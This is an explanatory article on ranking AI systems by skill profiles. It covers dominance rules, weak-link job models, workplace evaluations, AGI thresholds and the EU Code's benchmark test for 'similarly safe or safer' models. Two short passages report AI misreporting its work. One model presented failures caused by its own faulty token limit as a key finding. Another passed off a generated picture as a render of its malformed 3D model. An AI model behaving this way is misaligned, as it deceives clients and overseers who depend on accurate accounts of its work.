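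Jansen and colleagues tried the method on eight classifiers, with three measures of quality and 16 data sets. Ordinary stochastic dominance, which ignores the size of differences, ranked only two of the 28 pairs. The generalized version ranked gradient boosting above all the others. They also added a threshold that excludes utility functions under which some improvements are worth almost nothing. At the highest threshold the data allowed, only two pairs remained unranked.

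The statistical evidence was weaker. Only one difference was significant at the 5% level without a threshold. 15 were with a threshold of 0.00001, which didn't change the ranking in the sample. But testing every pair in both directions takes 56 tests, and two or three of those would be significant by chance even if all the classifiers were equally good.

A later study, *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024), used measures that were harder to combine. It compared seven classifiers on 80 OpenML data sets by accuracy, training time and running time, treating the times as ordered categories because they depend heavily on the computer. When dominance required one classifier to be at least as good as another on every measure and every data set, all seven were undominated. Generalized stochastic dominance left only three undominated.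 A simple decision tree beat four of the others, but the remaining 17 of the 21 pairs were unranked.

The method can also combine an automatic score with human opinions. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) compared human continuations of 50 passages with those from a small language model, using five methods of choosing the model's next word. It used the size of the differences in one automatic score, but only the order of the ratings from 1 to 5 that two people gave. None of the five methods dominated the human writing. This means the human writing was competitive, not that it was better, and the result would lose its statistical significance if more than one of the 50 passages came from a different population.

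### What each rule assumes and leaves unranked

The table compares the rules on ten skills, using the same model of random pairs. The figures for the range of weights are approximate and based on the assumption that scores are normally distributed with the same spread on every skill.

| Rule | What people must agree on | Circles | Pairs unranked, independent skills | Pairs unranked, correlation of 0.5 |
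|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The list of skills | No | 99.8% | 82% |
| One permitted loss | The list, and that any one loss is tolerable | Possible with ten or more agents | 98% | 64% |
| Every weighting that gives each skill 5–15% | The list, a common scale and the limits | No | 74% | 27% |
| Generalized stochastic dominance, no threshold | The list, which differences are meaningful, and that tasks come from one population | No | At least 99.8% | At least 82% |

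Without a threshold, generalized stochastic dominance allows utility functions that depend almost entirely on one skill, so an agent with a lower average on any skill can't dominate. This explains the last row of the table, which compares average scores on whole skills. Generalized stochastic dominance ranked more pairs than the stricter rules in both studies of classifiers, but those rules either required a win on every data set or ignored the size of differences.

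Generalized stochastic dominance therefore allows losses on individual tasks but not on a whole skill. It would leave A and B unranked however many tasks we gave them, because A is worse on average at the third skill. If a system may lose on one skill, A beats B, and would still win if its third score fell from 30 to 0. If each skill's weight must be between 25% and 40%, A also beats B, but only while its third score stays above 27.5.

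## From component skills to whole jobs

Employers care more about finished work than about component skills. If one agent dominates another, it will do every job at least as well, as long as the list of skills includes everything that affects the job and getting better at a skill never makes the work worse.

### When dominance carries over

Complete lists of component skills are hard to write. Ho (2026), in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, splits AI research into more than sixty tasks and acknowledges that some may be missing. A list can easily omit the skills that connect the others. Hughes and Alexander (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, point out that AI benchmarks mostly test parts of data science separately, so they wrote 40 complete projects, each with a marking guide. Most recent models did well on structured tasks, but their ability to complete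 whole projects varied considerably.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake that a test of separate skills might miss. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A system could be good at both running experiments and writing up results and still not notice that a result came from a faulty setup.

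Even a complete list of skills can omit whether an agent's failures at different skills fall on the same jobs. Suppose one agent succeeds 70% of the time at each of three skills and another succeeds 65% of the time, so the first dominates. If the first agent's failures are independent, it completes 34% of jobs that need all three skills. If the second agent fails at all three skills on the same jobs, it completes 65%. For dominance across skills to carry over to whole jobs, the comparison also has to account for which jobs each agent fails.

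The condition that better skills never make the work worse can fail when an agent uses a skill in the wrong place, although it seems safer because an agent can usually leave a skill unused. A customer service agent that becomes more persuasive might talk people out of refunds they are owed. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, gives a real example from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects. Asked for a floor plan and a picture of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not a render of that model. Without the image generator, it would have had to show the client the bad model or admit that it had failed.

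### Jobs that need every skill and jobs that need only one

When neither agent dominates, the better choice depends on how the job combines the skills. Suppose that A's scores (90, 90, 30) and B's scores (65, 65, 65) are percentage chances of success at each skill, and that the chances are independent.

| Job | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Needs all three skills | 24% | 27% |
| Needs any two | 86% | 72% |
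| Needs any one | 99% | 96% |

If a job needs all three skills, we multiply the chances of success at each, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.24 for A and 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.27 for B. If any one skill is enough, an agent fails only when it fails at all three, which happens 0.7% of the time for A and 4.3% for B.

On the job that needs every skill, A can't overtake B by perfecting one of its strong skills. Raising A's first score from 90 to 100 gives it 27.0%, just short of B's 27.5%. Raising its third score by four points is enough to put it ahead.

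If the chances aren't independent, A could complete anywhere from 10% to 30% of the jobs that need all three skills, and B anywhere from 0% to 65%. Each upper limit is the agent's lowest score, which it reaches when its failures fall on the same jobs as far as possible. B would therefore usually be the better choice for such jobs.

Economists have studied production in which every step matters. In 1993 Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. His model multiplies measures of how well workers perform each task, as we multiplied the chances above. Other weak-link models use a weighted power mean with a negative exponent, so strong inputs do little to make up for weak ones.

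In Kremer's model, fixing a weakness in one task helps more when the other tasks are done well. One more point on the third skill adds about 0.8 points to A's chance of completing the whole job, but only about 0.4 to B's. If A's third score rose from 30 to 90, its chance would increase from 24% to 73%. A system that is strong at almost everything can therefore go from failing most jobs to completing most of them when its developers fix one weakness.

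Weakness at one task cancels strength at many others when the job requires that task, other skills can't substitute for it, and nobody else is available to do it. If a person can do the task instead, the weakness only limits the gain. Suppose a job consists of ten one-hour tasks done in order, and a machine does nine of them instantly. If a person does the tenth, the job takes one hour instead of ten. Without that person, the job would never be finished, and even with them, making the machine better at the nine tasks wouldn't save any more time.

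In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) argues that although machines help people till, plant and harvest, farm output would fall to zero if nobody could do any farm work, because the machines would sit idle. Cotra says every major sector of the economy would still stop producing without human workers. A combine harvester is far better than a person at harvesting, but much of its value depends on having someone to drive it.

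### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do the work of its own staff. In the first round, summarised by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the work by the standards it uses for employees, and a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%.

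Hong and colleagues stress that a task scored at 65% is still a failure, since Epoch would reject or revise such work from a person. A model may also earn its points on the easier parts of a task. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

An average over the items in a marking guide lets good items make up for bad ones, but an employer may need every item to be right. If a guide had ten independent items, a model with an 82% chance on each would get all ten right about 14% of the time, and a model with a 65% chance about 1% of the time. The difference in how often two models get every item right could be much larger or smaller than the difference in their averages, depending on how often failures on different items occur together.

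In the next round, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the contractor standard at analysing a data centre.

Fable 5.2 may have done better because it is stronger at the skills Epoch's work needs. Or the work may depend on skills that benchmarks barely measure, such as deciding which result matters most. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

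Another set of realistic tasks gives the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, even though it was bad at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, while Epoch chose things its staff regularly do. Neither set is a fair sample of all work, so we can't conclude from either that its winner is better at real work in general.

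The choice of tasks also hides some progress. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing the tasks that models can do, the average on the remaining tasks will understate how much of the work AI can take over.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index covers 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026.

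| Model | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of the rise came from better test conditions. For Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, provided more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the first agent's work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the last four figures side by side, so changes in test conditions probably explain less of the jump from 17.9% to 41.3%.

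Anthropic's table also gives a rough check on whether models with better skills do better work. It reports scores for all three of Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on nine other tests. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on all nine and completed twice as many freelance projects. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra on six and lost on three, and the two completed almost the same number of projects. We would expect this if the tests measure skills that the projects require, but two pairs of models are little evidence, and Anthropic chose the tests.

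The Center for AI Safety found that models' success didn't fall as human completion time increased, and if anything rose slightly. It would have fallen if jobs were long chains of equally risky steps, because each extra step would add another chance of failure. A skilled professional can transcribe music quickly but the models can't do it, while they finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. Success seems to depend more on whether a project needs something the model can't do than on the number of steps.

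Judging the work takes many of the same skills as doing it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models. When used on two newer models, the judge still ranked models in roughly the right order but greatly overestimated their success. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect what it contains, and AI agents are still weak at using that kind of software.

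### Predicting suitability from skill profiles

If component skills determine how well a system does a job, its profile should predict which jobs suit it. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, developed a method for making such predictions:

1. They started with 18 cognitive capabilities, dropped two that raters couldn't score consistently, and merged the rest into eight dimensions, such as language, planning and keeping track of objects.
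2. Two language models rated how much of each capability 19,535 benchmark questions demand.
3. A statistical model estimated the profiles of six AI systems from Google and OpenAI, based on which questions they got right.
4. The researchers asked 410 employees in six areas of work to choose their five most important activities. For each one, the employees divided 100 points among the five capabilities that mattered most.
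5. The suitability score for an activity is the weighted geometric mean of the system's capabilities, with weights based on the employees' points.

Step 3 needs a rule for how a shortfall in one capability affects the answer to a question. Prunty and colleagues first calculate a margin for each capability that the question needs, which is the system's capability minus the demand. They then combine the K margins with a soft minimum:

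combined margin = −log[(e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + … + e^(−m_K)) / K].

A large shortfall makes one of the terms in the brackets very large, so it lowers the combined margin much more than an equal surplus raises it. Suppose a system exceeds the demand by 2 units on two capabilities and falls short by 2 on a third. For this system, the table compares the soft minimum with two simpler rules. It uses an S-curve to convert each result into a chance of success and ignores a constant that the model adds to every question.

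| Rule | Combined margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.67 | 66% |
| Soft minimum | −0.94 | 28% |
| Lowest margin | −2 | 12% |

The soft minimum is therefore a moderate version of a weak-link model. Prunty and colleagues tried several rules on 20 simulated systems with known profiles, and chose this one because it gave the best result for the capability that was hardest to estimate. They didn't base the choice on how well the rule fits real work.

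The accuracy figure comes from the same kind of simulation. When the researchers calculated suitability from the estimated profiles, they put two imaginary systems in the correct order 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the method can recover profiles if its assumptions are true. Nobody compared the scores with the quality of real work, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how well the method predicts who will do a job better.

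Among the six real systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first and Gemini 3 Flash second on all 18 work activities. But Flash's estimated score was slightly higher on combining and controlling information, at 5.06 to Pro's 4.90, a difference well within the margin of error. Pro led by 4.25 to 2.37 on planning, which employees weighted heavily in almost every activity. One system can therefore come first on every job in a list without dominating the others, if all the jobs need a similar mix of skills.

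The order was also fairly stable when Prunty and colleagues varied how far strengths could make up for weaknesses. On average, nearly 12 of the 15 pairs kept their order. Pro lost first place on only one activity, administration, and only under the rule that let strengths compensate most.

The scores have other limits. Employees rated how important each capability is to a job, not how much of it the job requires, so a system can rank first for a job and still be unable to do it. AI systems may also do a job differently from people. For example, human programmers rely on planning and memory of procedures, while Prunty and colleagues think AI often succeeds at coding by matching patterns. They also profiled models without tools. A program that tracks background changes can make up for a model's weakness at tracking objects, so the model's profile may be a poor predictor of how well a product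 built on it performs.

### Two agents as one

A company could use A and B together, with a router that sends each piece of work to whichever is better at it. With a perfect router, the combined system has the profile (90, 90, 65), so it dominates both A and B. The next table also shows routers that choose correctly 80% and 50% of the time.

| | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Job needing all three |
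|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 90 | 90 | 30 | 24% |
| B alone | 65 | 65 | 65 | 27% |
| Perfect router | 90 | 90 | 65 | 53% |
| Router, 80% correct | 85 | 85 | 58 | 42% |
| Coin toss | 77.5 | 77.5 | 47.5 | 29% |

The router that is right 80% of the time dominates neither agent, because it sometimes gives work to the agent that is weaker at it. At a job that needs all three skills, it is still far better than either agent, and even choosing an agent by coin toss is slightly better than using B.

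These figures apply only if the router can divide the job and pass unfinished work between A and B without losing anything. If it has to give the whole job to one of them, it can do no better than B's 27%. If A does its two parts and then hands over to B, the combination beats B alone only when more than about 52% of handovers succeed.

Real models offer similar opportunities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on the software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A user could send mathematics to GPT-6 Astra and programming to Fable 5.1. Routing by difficulty can also make sense. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for hard, complex or long tasks but expects it to be little better than Opus 5.5 for most others.

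A company can also use a router to deliberately make a product weaker on some subjects than the model it is named after. Anthropic sends many Fable 5.2 queries on cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, because the skills needed to answer them could also help someone launch a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

### The test setup

The same model can also get very different scores in different setups. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

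Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. This is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the same setup, but lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's best score. A common setup is a fairer test of which model performs better under identical conditions, but a buyer who can use the adapter has little reason to care how GPT-6.2 Astra does without it.

The same choice arises when we compare AI with people. Few employers would test an accountant without a spreadsheet, or an engineer without access to the earlier steps of a calculation. If people can use their normal tools and the machine can't, the result is weak evidence of which would do the job better. If both can use any tool, including each other, the test no longer compares a person with a machine.

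### Time, money and people

Extra attempts can change a profile too. If A gets three independent tries at the third skill, and something can reliably pick out a correct answer, its chance of success rises from 30% to about 66%, and its new profile of (90, 90, 66) dominates B's. But three tries would also raise B's third score to 96%, so a comparison that gives A more tries than B doesn't measure skill alone.

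More capable models may also be slower and more expensive. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 at $7.76 per task. If low cost counts as a skill, neither model dominates the other.

Speed and quality can also improve together. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. GPT-6 Astra dominates the older model on both measures.

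Cost matters even more for physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. But they are cost-competitive with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

For office work, whether AI saves time may depend on how long its output takes to check. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, checking an AI's version takes two, and the person has to start again if the work isn't good enough. With Fable 5's 15.8% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, trying the AI first takes 10.4 hours on average, longer than doing the project by hand. With Fable 5.2's 41.3%, it takes 7.9 hours. Under these assumptions, the AI saves time once its success rate passes 20%, long before it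 can match the professional on most projects. If the person can repair a failed attempt instead of starting again, the required success rate is even lower.

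## How human-level thresholds and safety comparisons use dominance

Whether an AI system has reached human level, or is no more dangerous than an older one, depends on the rule for comparing skill profiles. For example, a machine might outperform 99% of people at nine mental abilities but only 45% at the tenth, learning, while a person outperforms 55% of people at all ten.

| Rule for "human level" | Machine | Person |
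|---|---|---|
| Above the median on all ten abilities | Fails | Passes |
| At the 99th percentile on all ten | Fails | Fails |
| Above the median on at least eight | Passes | Passes |
| Average percentile of at least 90 | Passes | Fails |

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out Google DeepMind's framework for comparing AI systems with people. They drew on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to list ten faculties:

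- perception: taking in sights, sounds and text
- generation: producing text, speech, movements and computer actions
- attention: focusing on what matters for the task
- learning: acquiring new knowledge and skills
- memory: storing and retrieving information over time
- reasoning: drawing valid conclusions
- metacognition: monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions: planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches
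- problem solving: finding solutions in particular fields
- social cognition: interpreting social information and responding appropriately

Problem solving and social cognition are composites, because they use several of the other faculties together. The framework has three stages:

1. Test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
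2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. These ten percentages are its profile.

Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile. A system below the human median on at least one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten faculties will probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, since no sample covers the full range of human ability. They considered comparing systems with the best human score instead, but the uncertainty of a maximum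 is hard to estimate.

The two higher profiles are dominance tests against imaginary people, one at the median on everything and the other at the 99th percentile on everything. Burnell and colleagues don't say that matching either profile would make a system AGI.

Percentiles remove the need for a common unit across faculties, but testers still have to combine many tasks into one score for each faculty, and Burnell and colleagues leave the method open. Memory, for example, includes both general knowledge and the ability to remember particular events, so a model with encyclopaedic knowledge could get a high memory score and still forget what a user told it yesterday. Generation includes controlling a body or a robot, which Hendrycks and colleagues left off their list, so a chatbot's generation score depends on whether testers count physical control.

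They also leave speed out of the ten faculties and would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware. They would do the same for how willing a system is to take risks and how well its values match people's. They want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, but recognise that tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a question about history no longer tests its memory.

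Nobody can apply the framework in full yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and are working with academics to fill them. Their three example profiles describe hypothetical systems.

### How many people would pass

Fewer than half of people would score above the median on all ten faculties, because the half who fall below it are not the same people for every faculty. The framework doesn't include human results, so we can only estimate how many people would pass.

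The earlier model of correlated skills gives a rough estimate. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that someone is above the median on all ten is 1/11, or about 9%. The calculation is the same as for the chance that one random agent leads another on all ten skills.

| Correlation between faculties | Above the median on all ten | At the 99th percentile or higher on all ten |
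|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | Practically nobody |
| 0.3 | 4% | 1 person in 14 million |
| 0.5 | 9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.8 | 23% | 1 in 1,700 |

People's mental abilities usually have moderate positive correlations, so the middle rows are probably the most realistic. Even in the last row, more than three-quarters of educated adults would be below the median on at least one ability, so by the framework's standard they too would have significant cognitive weaknesses.

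Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on every faculty as able to match at least half of the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but not for all ten at once. If the correlation between faculties is 0.5, a system exactly at the median on all ten would match or beat only about 9% of people on every faculty. A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty fits its description much better. At most 1% of people can beat it on any given faculty, so at least 90% can't beat it on any of the ten. With the same correlation, the figure is about 93%.

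A test that few people would pass can still be useful. A company that plans to use one system for thousands of different jobs may want it to be at least as good as a typical employee at every skill. But failing such a test doesn't show that a system is less capable than a typical person.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "I do think we're there". The AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Their claims may be true under some definitions, but nobody can check them without knowing which one they meant.

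The Society compared GPT-6 Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It found no generally accepted test of AGI. Some of the proposals differ greatly. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, so a system without a body fails however well it does in exams.

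Some of GPT-6 Astra's results are impressive. It scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI. Many of the other scores are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra got 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but this is a percentage of tasks, not of people, so it doesn't show how close the model is to human level. For some of the proposed tests, including the imitation game, the Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models.

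The claims also raise the question of which system has to pass. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it. The Society notes that the combined abilities of several systems aren't evidence of what any one of them can do.

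Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, responded to Huang by pointing to a test with a definite rule. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks, and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. A system could therefore fail any two of the tasks completely and still meet their standard.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defined AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. This definition excludes physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. He concluded that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

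One of Mollick's tests was to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable 5.2 built a website covering 35 major works, with annotations drawn from Auden's own scholarship. He thinks this would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. However, the first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable 5.2 also explained the poems' rhythm and word choice without drawing on what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but did not find any of them itself.

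Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 to start a business. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers about planned park and water projects, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before the launch, so he learned much more about the model's ability to plan a business than to run one.

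Under Mollick's definition, a system could do worse than most experts at almost half of all computer tasks and still qualify as AGI. His verdict is stricter than his definition because he judges whole projects, in which one weak part can spoil the rest. If we count the literature course as one task, poor judgement about what readers enjoy may be enough to fail it, but Fable 5.2 probably does well on most of the parts if we divide the course into research, programming, fact-checking, design and taste. The same work could therefore count for or against AGI under his definition, depending on how we divide it into tasks.

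### Forecasts

A threshold with no exceptions isn't met until the slowest skill catches up, so a forecast can depend heavily on whether the question says "all" or "nearly all". Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 95% chance of being able to do each of 50 occupations by a certain year, independently of the others. Then there is an 8% chance that it can do all 50 by that year and a 96% chance that it can do at least 45.

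The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates from a panel asked when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047.

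Neither of these thresholds is harder in every way. The AI Futures Project compares AI with better performers, but its phrase "virtually all tasks" allows exceptions. The Forecasting Research Institute sets a lower bar within each occupation, but a single occupation where AI falls short is enough to delay the date the threshold is met. Its question also excludes occupations that are mainly physical, which the AI Futures Project's threshold does not.

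The forecasters and the timing also differ, so we can't tell how much of the roughly 20-year gap comes from the wording. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the strongest of this year's models came out. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply in November, mainly because it estimates that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. Extending the separate trends for four broad skills gives crossing dates in 2027 and 2028, but success in every occupation may require many other skills.

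An older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), isolates the effect of wording. Of the 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in 2023, some forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast when machines would be able to do this for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

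| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The researchers received one question or the other at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was later. Perhaps people asked about "every task" imagine typical tasks, while people asked about "every occupation" look for an exception. The occupation group also had to name a job likely to be among the last that machines could do, which may have drawn attention to the hardest cases.

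These dates are now mainly of historical interest, because AI has improved so much since 2023. But because wording affects forecasts, comparing two of them by their dates alone can be misleading. A forecast for "every" occupation and one for "virtually all" tasks could differ by decades even if the same people made both.

### The EU test for "similarly safe or safer" models

Safety rules use dominance in the opposite direction, to show that a new model is no more capable than one a company has already assessed. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice explains how they can do this and singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's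 *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

The Code eases some duties when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk. The company doesn't have to appoint independent outside evaluators for that risk, or give them access to the model after release. If the new model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the regulator. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the company may be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety framework and report.

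This can save a company a lot of work when it releases several models together. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models as an example. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it has very little extra to do for them.

A reference model must have been through the full risk assessment, with acceptable results, or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The company must know enough about how it works and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Under Appendix 2.2 of the Code, the new model then has to meet three conditions:

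1. The company can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to" the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
3. There is no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, uses or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other good reason to expect one.

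The new model must score no higher than the reference model on each relevant benchmark, so a lower average isn't enough. This means the reference model must weakly dominate the new one, with two exceptions. The Code lets the company ignore differences within the margin of error and minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

The condition covers only relevant benchmarks, so the company has to choose them and justify its conclusion to the regulator. An online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, worded slightly differently, calls for benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities but still requires every score to be no higher.

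Another comparison in the Code is much vaguer. A company doesn't have to protect a model against theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The Code doesn't specify whether the model has to be inferior at everything. If a lower average were enough, a company could leave a model unprotected even if it was far better at cyberattacks than any model that anyone can download.

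### Why an average would be a poor safety test

Suppose a reference model scores (60, 60, 60) on biology, hacking and poetry, and a new model scores (85, 60, 35). Both average 60, but the new model could give more help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and its weaker poetry doesn't reduce that danger. The dominance test therefore correctly rejects the new model.

With dominance, evaluators also don't have to agree on how much biology matters compared with hacking. If the list contains every relevant skill, and getting better at one never reduces the risk, a model that scores no higher than another on any skill is no riskier, however the skills are weighted.

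Unranked pairs are also less of a problem here than in a definition of superintelligence. If the two profiles cross, the company has to do the full assessment. This may waste time on a safe model, but that is usually less harmful than skipping the assessment of a dangerous one.

The margin of error matters a great deal, though. Suppose two models are equally good at ten skills, and chance affects each test independently. The new model has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring no higher on any of the ten tests. If the company ignores leads of up to two standard errors, the chance that the new model has no larger lead on any test is about 79%. But the same margin could let through a model that is slightly better at everything.

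Small increases can also add up. If each new model is allowed to score one point higher than the last, the fifth new model can be five points ahead of the original on every test. Comparing each model with the last model that had its own full assessment would prevent this.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued for a looser rule while the Code was still a draft. It proposed that a modified model should qualify if it scored no higher than the original in most relevant categories. It suggested six: general reasoning, science and mathematics, spatial understanding, long inputs, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software engineering.

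Under that proposal, a model could be much better at both autonomy and software engineering, which are useful for cyberattacks, as long as it did no better in the other four categories. If each model that qualified could become the next reference, three steps could raise every score. The first model could gain 20 points in two categories, the second in another two and the third in the last two. Each would pass the majority test against the one before, but the third would be 20 points ahead of the original in all six. The final Code kept the requirement that no score be higher.

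### What the benchmarks miss

A dominance test can give the wrong result if it omits a relevant skill. If the company leaves biology off the list in the earlier example, the reference model scores (60, 60) and the new one scores (60, 35). The reference model then dominates on the measured skills, even though the new model is 25 points better at biology. Adding more tests of poetry or hacking wouldn't reveal the problem.

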